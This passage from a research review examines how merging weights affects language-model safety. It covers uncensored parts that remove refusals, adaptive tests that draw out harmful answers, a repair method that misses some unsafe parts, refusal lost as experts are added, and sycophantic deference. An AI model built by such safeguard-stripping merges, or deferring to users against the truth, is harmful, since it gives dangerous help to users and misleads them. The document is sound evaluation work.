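| Mathematics, accuracy | 0.685 to 0.763 | Engagement: 0.513 to 0.472 |
| Programming tutor, accuracy | 0.640 to 0.713 | Engagement: 0.338 to 0.266 |
| General questions, honesty | 0.304 to 0.469 | Helpfulness: 0.575 to 0.645; truthfulness: 0.190 to 0.338 |

The tutor lost about a fifth of its engagement score, while honesty guidance improved both of the other objectives. Honesty guidance raised truthfulness slightly more than truthfulness guidance did (0.338 against 0.330), which suggests that the two scorers reward similar text. Guidance towards one objective is therefore harmless to another when their scorers rate similar candidates highly, but less so when the scorers compete. Shen and colleagues did not include harmlessness or refusal as objectives. These are likely to compete with helpfulness on dangerous requests,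 where a scorer that rewards only helpfulness would rate a candidate that answers above one that refuses.

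## Skill experts merged into a safety-trained model

Running an extra expert or scorer at every step slows generation, so developers who want to add a skill to a chat model often merge weights instead. They multiply the skill expert's task vector by a merge weight λ and add the result to the chat model's weights. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi et al., 2026) reports tens of thousands of such merges on public sites. The log-odds bound for combined probabilities doesn't apply to these merges, because adding weights isn't the same as adding outputs, so the evidence has to come from testing merged models.

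In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merge methods pass on a model's misalignment along with its skill, so one unsafe model can make the whole merge unsafe. As a remedy, they generated synthetic examples of safe behaviour and of each skill, then optimised the merging weights to do well on both. This made the merges safer, but the developer has to repeat the optimisation for every new merge. They measured safety by having a classifier grade responses to a fixed set of prompts, a kind of measurement that Ma and colleagues question.

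### 120 merges on three chat models

Ma and colleagues started from three safety-trained chat models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They merged each one separately with a harmless mathematics expert and with an "uncensored" model, a public copy of the same chat model with its refusals removed. Using four merge methods and five merge weights, they produced 120 merged models.

They then gave each model 400 harmful requests and used two classifiers to judge the responses. A response counted as harmful only if both classifiers labelled it harmful, so the test measures unsafe compliance rather than the refusal rate. On 100 responses, this rule matched the researchers' hand labels 84% of the time. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, with task arithmetic as the merging method.

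| Chat model and added part | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

The uncensored part made Qwen and Llama less safe, as Hammoud and colleagues would have predicted, and the effect grew with its weight. The mathematics expert appeared to make both models safer. Mistral answered nearly half the requests harmfully before any merging, and the mathematics expert reduced its safety as much as the uncensored part did. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned model tolerates a harmless merge, while any merge makes a weakly aligned one less safe. That fits their results,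 but Mistral is the only weakly aligned model they tested, so something else about Mistral could be responsible.

The merge method hardly mattered, with all four methods giving rates within 3.5 percentage points of one another at a given merge weight. I wouldn't conclude that the method never matters, because each of these merges adds a single task vector, and one of the methods' main purposes is to resolve conflicts between several. TIES, for instance, trims small changes and then, where experts change a parameter in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction, a step that has no effect with only one expert.

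The apparent safety gain from mathematics comes mostly from how the classifiers score the requests for copyrighted text among the 400. The classifiers often marked answers to these requests as harmful, but the benchmark's official check, which looks for word-for-word copying, found none in the answers it examined from Qwen and its mathematics merges. Ma and colleagues therefore don't treat the gain as a real safety benefit. The mathematics expert seems to have barely changed the safety of Qwen and Llama, at least on fixed prompts.

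### Adaptive testing

A fixed prompt gives the model one chance to fail. In an adaptive test, the tester keeps changing the input based on the model's behavior, up to a set budget, as a determined user might. Ma and colleagues expected merged models to do worse under adaptive tests because earlier research had found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. A merge could leave those tokens unchanged and still damage whatever else keeps the model safe.

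Adaptive tests are slow, so the main one used a random sample of 50 requests. The table compares its results with those from fixed prompts on the same 50 requests, at a merge weight of 0.6.

| Model | Fixed prompts | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmerged | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen with mathematics | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen with uncensored part | 52% | 54% |
| Llama, unmerged | 20% | 22% |
| Llama with mathematics | 6% | 12% |
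| Llama with uncensored part | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral, unmerged | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral with mathematics | 64% | 54% |
| Mistral with uncensored part | 58% | 68% |

Qwen and Llama look about equally safe on fixed prompts, but only Llama remained as safe under the adaptive test. With 50 requests, most individual differences are uncertain. The difference is clearer for Qwen's mathematics merge because both tests used the same requests. Eight requests that were safe under fixed prompts became unsafe under the adaptive test, and none changed from unsafe to safe. With five times the budget, the unsafe rate for that merge rose to 40%, while Llama's stayed at 12%.

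Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to make a general gap between fixed-prompt and adaptive tests their headline result only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap averaged 20 points on Qwen but only 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, so they instead reported the weaker but better-supported claim that fixed-prompt scores don't predict adaptive ones.

They then added three more chat models and a second test, which puts each request in six fixed wordings instead of one, without adapting to the model. This test was harder for most of the models. The mathematics merges again used a weight of 0.6.

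| Chat model | Fixed: unmerged | Fixed: with mathematics | Harder test: unmerged | Harder test: with mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Llama's mathematics merges scored 22% to 24% on this test. Gemma was the safest of the six chat models on fixed prompts, but it gave harmful answers to most requests on the harder test.

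But Gemma did this before anyone merged anything into it. The mathematics merges of Gemma and the smaller Qwen were about as safe as the unmerged models, which were themselves less safe than the fixed prompts suggested. Only the larger Qwen got noticeably worse, by 16 percentage points. That is eight requests out of 50, so it could be chance. Ma and colleagues also say the weakness was there before merging, although their abstract reports harmful-answer rates of 60% to 76% for "safe-looking merges", which could easily lead a reader to think that merging caused them.

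Merging an unsafe part into a model can destroy real robustness. Before the merge, Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 12% of requests on fixed prompts and 16% on the harder test. After it was merged with the uncensored part, those rates rose to 42% and 72%. A developer who tested only on fixed prompts would have seen the loss but underestimated it.

One adaptive test isn't enough either. In the main test, Gemma's mathematics merge gave harmful answers to 4% of requests and Phi's to 32%, but Gemma's had the higher rate under the harder test. Ma and colleagues think the main test works badly on some model families at a fixed budget. All of these rates are lower limits, since a more persistent tester could find more failures.

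### What SubSafe-Merge repairs

Ma and colleagues' repair works on the task vector before the merge. They first estimate which directions in the weights carry refusals, by subtracting the weights of an uncensored copy of the chat model from those of the chat model itself. They then remove the component of the task vector that lies along those directions and merge the rest:

merged weights = chat model's weights + λ × (task vector − its component along the safety directions)

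The method requires no training data or harmful examples. It also provides a warning sign called the overlap, which is the share of the task vector's squared length that lies along the safety directions. The overlap was about 0.001 for experts in mathematics, coding, medicine, finance and law, and 0.99 for the uncensored part.

The table gives harmful-answer rates for merges with the uncensored part at a weight of 0.6, before and after the repair, and the percentage of GSM8K mathematics problems solved.

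| Chat model | Fixed: unmerged / merged / repaired | Main adaptive test: unmerged / merged / repaired | Mathematics: merged / repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20 / 46 / 18 | 48 / 54 / 36 | 80 / 80 |
| Llama | 17 / 31 / 18 | 22 / 34 / 16 | 69 / 71 |
| Mistral | 48 / 59 / 48 | 50 / 68 / 66 | 49 / 49 |

The repair restored fixed-prompt safety to the unmerged model's level each time, without reducing mathematics performance. The Qwen and Llama scores that fell below the unmerged model's are probably noise. On the harder adaptive test, the repaired Qwen merge matched unmerged Qwen at 76%, but the repaired Mistral merge did not return to the level of unmerged Mistral.

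These results are less impressive than they look. Ma and colleagues estimated the safety directions from an uncensored copy made in the same way as the part they merged, which partly explains the overlap near 1. If 99.3% of a vector's squared length lies along the directions that the repair removes, the remainder is about 8% as long as the original. The repaired model is then almost the same as the unmerged chat model, so it should be about as safe. The preserved mathematical ability also shows little, because the uncensored part hadn't added any. Unmerged Qwen also solves 80% of the problems. A better test would merge a part that had learned a real skill and lost its refusals along these same directions, so that the repair would have to separate the skill from the loss of refusals.

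The repair is narrow, as results with parts from other sources show. Each of these parts is merged into Qwen at a weight of 0.6, and the rates are for fixed prompts, on which unmerged Qwen scores 20%.

| Added part | Overlap | Merged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored, made in the same way | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Uncensored, second source | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Uncensored, third source | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |
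| General instruction-following, harmless data | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |

The third uncensored part has the same overlap as a genuine skill, so the warning sign does not detect it. Ma and colleagues examined six public uncensored models. Five gave harmful answers to at least 42% of the requests, but only one of those five had an overlap above a third. A developer can catch the other four by testing each downloaded part on harmful requests before merging it, which Ma and colleagues agree is the more sensitive check. On the main adaptive test, merges with the second and third parts changed little after the repair, going from 50% to 54% and from 62% to 60%.

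The last row shows that skill data can make a model less safe even when it contains nothing harmful. A coding expert left Qwen's safety near its starting level, at 24% on fixed prompts and 50% on the main adaptive test, but an expert trained on ordinary instructions raised the fixed-prompt rate by about eight points, probably because almost every request in ordinary instruction data gets an answer. The repair can't undo this change because it lies outside the safety directions.

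*SafeMERGE* (2025) takes a related approach, merging a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned layers have drifted from safe behaviour. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues report fewer harmful outputs on three models and two tasks, with little or no loss of skill. Ma and colleagues ran a version of the method on Qwen with the uncensored part. It cancelled the changes in 57 of 339 layers and gave nearly the same results as their own repair on fixed prompts, mathematics and the harder test.

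### Safety as one expert among five

Ma and colleagues' merges keep the chat model's own safety training in the sum at full strength. A developer may instead start from a model without safety training, train one expert for safety and others for skills, and merge them all. MergeBench, by He and colleagues, tests this case with five experts, one each for safety, mathematics, coding, instruction following and multilingual understanding. They trained the safety expert on about 348,000 examples, some harmful and some benign.

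The paper compares eight merge methods, one of them in two versions, on eight starting models. It measures the share of each expert's score that the merged model keeps, averaged over the five areas. It also measures how much of the starting model's general ability remains, on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation.

| Merge method | Experts' scores kept | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|
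| Localize-and-Stitch | 89.7% | 87.8% |
| Localize-and-Stitch, without data | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| RegMean | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| TIES | 84.8% | 91.7% |
| Plain averaging | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| DARE | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Fisher merging | 83.0% | 85.7% |

Localize-and-Stitch performs best on the experts' skills. It finds the part of the network that each expert relies on and copies only that part into the starting model. TIES and plain averaging keep more general ability but less of what the experts learned. The starting model mattered more than the merging method. Merges kept 57% to 81% of the experts' scores on the untuned Llama 3.2 3B and 92% to 99% on its instruction-tuned version. He et al. suggest that experts trained from an instruction-tuned model stay closer together because they share more of their training.

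He and colleagues publish only the five-area average, so their results don't show how much of the safety expert's score each method keeps. With an average of 89.7%, safety could have fallen to 48.5% if the other four areas kept their full scores. Several of the methods tune their settings on validation data that includes safety prompts, but they typically apply one scaling factor to every expert. Raising that factor strengthens safety and mathematics together, so it can't give safety a larger share.

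### How refusals change as experts join

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* provides some of the missing numbers. It reports refusal rates for merges of the same five kinds of expert, including every possible subset. Its main result is that a merged model's average prediction error falls as the number of experts k rises. The remaining improvement shrinks roughly as 1/k, so most of the benefit comes from the first few experts. The paper doesn't extend this law to refusals.

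The table shows these rates averaged over all task-arithmetic merges of a given size, with and without the safety expert, on one set of harmful requests.

| Experts merged | Llama 3.1 8B, with safety | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Llama 3.2 3B, with safety | Llama 3.2 3B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 39% | 89% | 29% |
| 2 | 75% | 35% | 49% | 31% |
| 3 | 65% | 33% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 | 54% | 34% | 38% | 33% |
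| 5 | 43% | – | 36% | – |

With all five experts merged, the larger model refuses about half as often as its safety expert did alone. The smaller model refuses 36% of the time, compared with 33% for the merge of the other four, so its safety expert has almost no effect. The paper's average refusal rates hide this decline because they include merges without a safety expert. For the larger model, they are 48%, 51%, 52%, 50% and 43% as experts are added. The average over all benchmarks rises from 0.41 to 0.47 over the same range, so a developer who looked only at that average would keep adding experts.

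Some of the decline comes from dilution. The experts' equal weights add up to a fixed total, so the safety expert's share of the change falls from all of it to a fifth when five experts are merged. The other experts' scores fall for the same reason. In the five-way merge on the larger model, the mathematics score is 81% of the mathematics expert's, and the coding score is 78% of the coding expert's on one test. The refusal rate is 52% of the safety expert's on this set of requests and 80% on a second set, where the skill experts already refused about half the time. Instruction following fell the most, to 46% of its expert's score.

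Dilution can't explain which merges do badly, though. The next table shows the larger model's safety expert merged with one skill expert at a time. The skill names here are based on the experts' scores, because the paper's labels don't match what the experts are good at.

| Merged with the safety expert | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Coding | 86% |
| Instruction following | 84% |
| Multilingual understanding | 76% |
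| Mathematics | 54% |
| Coding, instruction following and multilingual together | 74% |
| All four skills | 43% |

Merging three skill experts with the safety expert did less damage than merging the mathematics expert alone, even though the safety expert's share was a quarter rather than a half. This couldn't have been predicted from the experts' own refusal rates. By itself, the mathematics expert refuses 37% of these requests, and the coding expert refuses 33%. If merging averaged the log-odds of refusing, safety with mathematics would refuse about 62% and safety with coding about 60%.

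One possible reason is that the mathematics expert moved further from the starting model. In MergeBench, He and colleagues trained theirs on about 591,000 problems, compared with 110,000 examples for coding and 30,000 for instruction following, and added a round of reinforcement learning on the larger models. If the experts in the scaling study had similar training, the mathematics task vector may be larger than the others, so it would have more influence on the merged model even at equal weight.

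The merge method also seems to matter more here than it did for Ma and colleagues. Pairs that included the safety expert refused 75% of the time on average with task arithmetic, but only 54% with TIES. With five experts merged, the two methods were close, at 43% and 46%. I'd treat this comparison as rough, because several rows of the TIES results repeat numbers from other rows, which suggests copying errors.

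Unlike the Llama merges, the Gemma 2 2B merges all refused between 81% and 90% of the requests, whether or not they included the safety expert. They also followed instructions much better, so the Gemma experts probably started from the instruction-tuned version, which already refuses such requests. In that case, every expert would inherit that behavior, and averaging them wouldn't weaken it.

### Merges that keep or improve refusals

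Much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether the safety training is in the starting model or is one of several task vectors being merged. In the first case, safety is lost only if the skill expert damages it, and a narrow skill merged at a moderate weight often doesn't. In the second, safety weakens as the other vectors are added, even if none of them opposes it. Studies that merge a skill into a safe model can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from studies that merge a safety expert with skill experts, and both can be right.

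The most encouraging results come from adding safety to a skilled model that lacks it. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* does this with a method called MergeAlign. It starts with Llama 3 experts in medicine and finance that had either lost some of their safety in training or never had any. It then interpolates between each expert's task vector and an alignment vector, which is the change in weights that alignment training produced. The merged models were much safer and lost little or none of their specialist skill. This is compatible with the five-expert results, where the safety expert also did well when paired with most single skills. Refusal can even survive a merge that damages the other skill, as happened when *Asymmetric Collapse* merged refusal with an expert in grading harm.

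The merge weight matters most when the two parts really differ in safety. On Qwen, raising the weight from 0.2 to 1.0 increased harmful answers by 34 points with the uncensored part, but reduced them by 7 points with the mathematics part. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned models back toward their untuned versions to recover some of the calibration lost in tuning. On ToxiGen, safety scores fell as the untuned share rose, and levelled off near the untuned models' scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat (60% to 62% for Qwen), but that test measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse to share it.

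The same paper argues that such a merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and that it adds no new risk because the base model is already public. The second claim is reasonable for that kind of merge. The first is an assumption about how networks behave between two sets of weights, and a merged model's behavior doesn't reliably fall between that of its parts. In the scaling study, the merge of the safety and coding experts refused more often than either expert alone, and the merge of the coding and instruction-following experts refused less often than either (28%, against 33% and 45%). Each result is within a few points of one of the two experts, so either could be chance, but there is no guarantee that a merge will be at least as safe as its less safe part.

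For a harmless skill, the starting model explains more of the variation in safety than the merge weight or the method does. At a weight of 0.6, the Mistral mathematics merge gave harmful answers to 65% of fixed prompts and the Llama mathematics merge to 8%. The unmerged models already differed by 31 of those 57 points. The choice of test can matter just as much, since changing only the test raised the Gemma mathematics merge's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 60%. Ma and colleagues note that *SafeMERGE*, MergeAlign and most other work on safer merging relied on fixed prompts, so their good results may also depend on a test that the unmerged models would have passed just as easily.

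## Refusal merged with the grading of harm

Some systems need to grade how harmful a request is, as well as refuse harmful requests, so that they can warn the user in some cases and decline in others. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged an expert in refusing with an expert in grading harm. The merged models refused almost as often as the refusal expert but lost nearly all of the ability to grade harm.

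Both experts started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google chat model with about a billion weights. Choudhary and colleagues trained the first on WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with responses. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, the set includes harmful requests, many disguised to get past a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look similar, meant to discourage over-refusal.

The second expert learned from about 9,000 medical prompts to state a prompt's level of harm instead of refusing. In *CARES*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models write these prompts at four levels. A prompt about sharing intensive-care beds fairly is level 0, and one about exaggerating symptoms to get admitted sooner is level 1. A prompt about persuading a patient to have off-the-books surgery is level 2, and one about systematically overbilling insurers is level 3.

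### Four merges, or really three

Choudhary and colleagues gave the experts equal weight and merged them in four ways. Linear merging averages the models' parameters. SLERP normally follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line, but these models were so close together that it gave practically the same result as averaging. The third method was TIES. The fourth, DARE-TIES, deletes a random share of each expert's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, a step from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), and then applies TIES.

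| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Benign requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The refusal rates are surprisingly high, given that the grading expert almost never refuses. If merging had averaged the two experts' log-odds of refusing, the merged model would have refused about 20% of attacks.

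The grading scores are too low to result from bad grading alone. Chen and colleagues generated equal numbers of prompts at each of the four levels, so a model that always gave the same level should score roughly 25%. A score below 1% probably means that the model rarely states a level, which would also explain the starting model's 0.3%. The merged models may therefore have stopped stating levels, lost the ability to tell them apart, or both. Comparing the probabilities they assign to the four levels would help show which.

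The merged models did keep a coarser ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal expert refuses 88.0% of attacks and 26.2% of benign requests, a gap of 61.8 percentage points. The linear merge does about as well, with a gap of 62.1 points, while TIES and DARE-TIES narrow the gap to 56.5 and 58.2 points. Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into "broad refusal", which is too strong for the linear merge.

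### Does the larger task vector win?

The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A value near zero is ordinary, as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the task vectors of randomly chosen public models are also largely at right angles.

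The vectors differed much more in length. In each layer, the refusal vector's length was between 0.84 and 1.41, and the grading vector's was between 0.20 and 0.35. Choudhary and colleagues propose that the refusal vector overwhelmed the grading vector because it was 4 to 5 times longer.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, a method that keeps only the changes to each weight that go in the dominant direction. If refusal training raises a weight by 0.004 and grading training lowers it by 0.001, plain averaging raises it by 0.0015, while TIES raises it by the full 0.004 and discards the grading change. When the two changes had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal change 73.5% of the time.

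The explanation is weaker for linear merging. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki et al., 2025) proves that when two task vectors are at right angles, their sum points mostly along the longer one. If the refusal and grading vectors are at right angles and the refusal vector is four to five times as long, their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98 with the refusal vector and 0.20 to 0.24 with the grading vector. But averaging still adds half of the grading vector, however long the refusal vector is. The refusal vector can spoil the grading only by changing the model's responses to grading prompts, and we can't tell from its length alone whether it does.

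Half of the grading vector may also be too little by itself for accurate grading. Yoshida and colleagues warn that simply rescaling a task vector can severely reduce accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues do not report testing the starting model with half the grading vector and no refusal vector. If that model also graded only 13% of prompts correctly, the size of the refusal vector would explain little of the linear result.

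### The rerun with equal amounts of data

The refusal expert had been trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grading expert, which could have made its task vector longer. Choudhary and colleagues therefore retrained the refusal expert on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Benign requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained refusal expert | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
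| Linear and SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

DARE-TIES reversed the pattern, with the best grading of any merge and the lowest refusal rate. Its figures for attacks and benign requests are almost the same as the starting model's, so the merge seems to have undone the refusal training altogether. Its grading still scores below a model that always gives the same level.

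Grading didn't recover with the other methods. It fell slightly under linear merging, from 12.7% to 10.5%, although a smaller refusal vector should have interfered less.

Choudhary and colleagues take the rerun as causal support for the size explanation, with the caveat that the retrained expert was also weaker at refusing. The size of its task vector and the strength of its refusals changed together, so the rerun can't separate their effects. The evidence that the vector shrank is also indirect. The share of changes larger than 0.002 fell about fortyfold, but only 0.1% of changes were that large to begin with, so the drop is weak evidence about the vector's overall length.

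A cleaner test, which the paper leaves to future work, would keep the original refusal expert and scale its task vector down to the length of the grading vector. In a linear merge, weights of about 0.18 for refusal and 0.82 for grading, instead of 0.5 for each, would come close to this.

### Size in other merges

Yoshida and colleagues ran a more controlled test on image models. They trained one expert at ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector 5 to 7 times longer, and then merged experts for eight tasks. Average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.1% under TIES and from 70.4% to 63.6% under task arithmetic. They then shrank the long vector and briefly retrained that expert to reproduce its earlier outputs. Accuracy recovered to 73.1% under TIES and 70.0% under task arithmetic, which is good evidence that a difference in task vector length can damage a merge.

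Yet a much larger difference can be harmless. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) merged two mathematics experts, one trained on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The first expert's task vector was about 30 times longer. Merging with TIES gave an average score of 37.8 on six mathematics tests, below both experts (44.1 and 45.5), but adding the two vectors at full strength gave about 46.9, above both. These experts had the same task, though, whereas a refusal and a grade are competing responses to one request.

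Size also predicted little in *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied 190 pairs of image models. The best predictor of a good merge was whether the two models' gradients were similar, meaning that correcting their errors required similar changes. Leaving out every measure of the task vectors' geometry, including the ratio of their lengths, lowered the correlation between predicted and actual success by only about 0.01.

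This may be because the task vectors hardly varied in length. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports that image experts trained under one fixed procedure have task vectors of similar length. When the training differed, the lengths differed too, and merges worked better when the vectors were short and similar in length. The paper proposes shrinking every vector to the length of the shortest before averaging. *EnchTable* (2025) similarly scales a safety vector to a length comparable to that of the skill expert's vector, so that it damages the skill less.

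### Copying refusals from one model to another

Under the size explanation, a longer refusal vector pushes a model more strongly towards refusing. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) give a reason to doubt that the relationship is so simple. In two pairs of models, each made up of a safety-trained model and an untrained one of the same architecture, they copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the untrained one.

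Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Zong and colleagues' larger test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the other model had answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced only 8. The total of 69 is well short of the safety-trained model's 100, which suggests that the two parts work together.

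The MLP weights also carried over mistakes, making the model refuse 33 of 100 benign requests, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Zong and colleagues chose benign requests likely to reveal over-refusal, so 33% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

They then split the MLP layers into blocks of four and copied one block at a time, each time choosing the block that raised refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six original searches, which covered both pairs of models and three sets of harmful requests. In the larger test, refusals rose to 64 with six of the seven blocks copied, then fell to 61 with all seven. Refusals also dropped at some point in five of the six original searches, once from 24 to 19 out of 30.

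Some of these drops are probably chance. At most steps, the search kept the best of several noisy counts, which tends to exaggerate the peak, and there was only one option at the last step. But if the larger drops are real, adding more safety-trained weights can make a model refuse less. The length of a task vector would then be a poor guide to how much of its behaviour survives. Zong and colleagues copied weights at full strength instead of averaging them, so their results don't directly test Choudhary and colleagues' merges.

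### Choosing a merge by its refusal rate

A developer who compared the four original merges only by refusal rate would choose DARE-TIES, at 85.3%. That merge grades almost nothing correctly and refuses more benign requests than any of the others. Its poor grading would matter to anyone who wanted different responses to different levels of harm. In Chen and colleagues' scoring scheme, a cautious answer earns full credit for a mildly harmful request, half credit for a moderately harmful one and none for a severe one. A model can't follow such a policy reliably if it sorts requests only into "harmful" and "harmless".

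Measurements of language models' internal representations make this kind of loss plausible. *HARC* (2026) reports that models from five families represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the internal change that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the direction that marks harm, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. A merge could therefore damage one of these representations and preserve the other. Choudhary and colleagues didn't make these measurements on their merged models, so nobody knows whether those models still represent the level of harm internally.

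Their result shows that a high refusal rate can hide the loss of a finer safety skill, but not how often this happens. They tested one small model and one pair of tasks, always with equal weights. Other weights might have kept more of both skills.

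## Honesty after merging

Calling a model honest can mean that it gives true answers, that it admits when it doesn't know, or that its confidence matches its accuracy. Training can improve one of these and damage another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and is 60% confident in each answer. If training raises its confidence to 95% without changing any answers, the model is as truthful as before but badly calibrated. If training instead makes it say "I don't know" to half the questions, regardless of whether it would have answered correctly, it makes 20 false statements instead of 40. It would score better on a test that counts only false statements, although it now gives 30 true answers instead of 60. Evasive answers made the TruthfulQA results for proxy-tuning harder to interpret in a similar way. The measures can also improve together, as they did when an honesty scorer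 guided decoding.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, also has separate parts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models from five families at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models mostly did not abandon a stated answer when the user objected, but every model that had been through later training showed this behavior. If the objection named another answer, most of these later models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

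### Training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with training one model on all the data at once. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used ten preference datasets, which pair a better response with a worse one, to train five experts from each model. There was one expert each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one for helpfulness and honesty together, and one for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

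The honesty score is the share of responses to 500 difficult user questions in which GPT-4 found no made-up information. It doesn't measure calibration or separate true answers from admissions of ignorance. The harmlessness score averages the share of safe responses to harmful prompts and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers. The table gives both shares.

| Model and training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Safe on harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
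|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 59.6 | 55.0 | 66.0 | 89.8 | 42.1 |
| Llama, honesty | 59.0 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 58.8 | 53.3 | 60.1 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Mistral, starting model | 41.7 | 62.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 42.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, honesty | 40.6 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
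| Mistral, harmlessness | 41.9 | 59.0 | 77.5 | 85.4 | 69.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training improves helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. Llama's average scores support the claim about helpfulness training, but Mistral's honesty score fell. On both models, helpfulness training raised the harmlessness score only by reducing over-refusal, and responses to harmful prompts became less safe.

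The second claim, that honesty and harmlessness conflict, has a similar problem. Honesty training made both models safer on harmful prompts, but lowered their harmlessness scores because they refused harmless prompts more often. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by about three points and Llama's by less than one question in 500. With this many questions, even a three-point difference could be due to chance, so I wouldn't treat the conflict as established.

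### Merging compared with mixed data

Yang and colleagues then merged the five experts using 12 existing methods and their own method, RESM. RESM splits each layer's task vector into its main directions, reduces the overlap between experts, and gives more weight to experts with unusually large changes. For comparison, they trained single models on mixed data, choosing the mixture by fixed ratios, a reward model's scores, or a measure of conflict between datasets. The table shows the honesty scores.

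| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Honesty expert alone | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Three kinds of mixed data | 54.7 to 55.6 | about 62.0 |
| Twelve existing merge methods | 53.0 to 59.3 | 56.1 to 61.8 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 61.5 |

On Llama, seven of the 12 existing methods beat the best data mixture. On Mistral, every merge scored below the starting model and all three mixtures. Four of Mistral's five experts had lower honesty scores than the starting model, and the expert trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored only 50.6. The honesty expert's contribution therefore had to offset those of four others, as the safety expert's did in the five-way merges described earlier.

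The conflict-resolving step in TIES may also reduce honesty. Yang and colleagues tested four merge methods with and without this step on each model, and honesty scores were lower with it in all eight comparisons. In seven of the eight, the model with the step also answered more harmless prompts. A model that answers more questions has more chances to make something up, so the honesty score may partly measure caution. But caution can't fully explain the scores, because harmlessness training made Mistral refuse more harmless prompts and its honesty score still fell.

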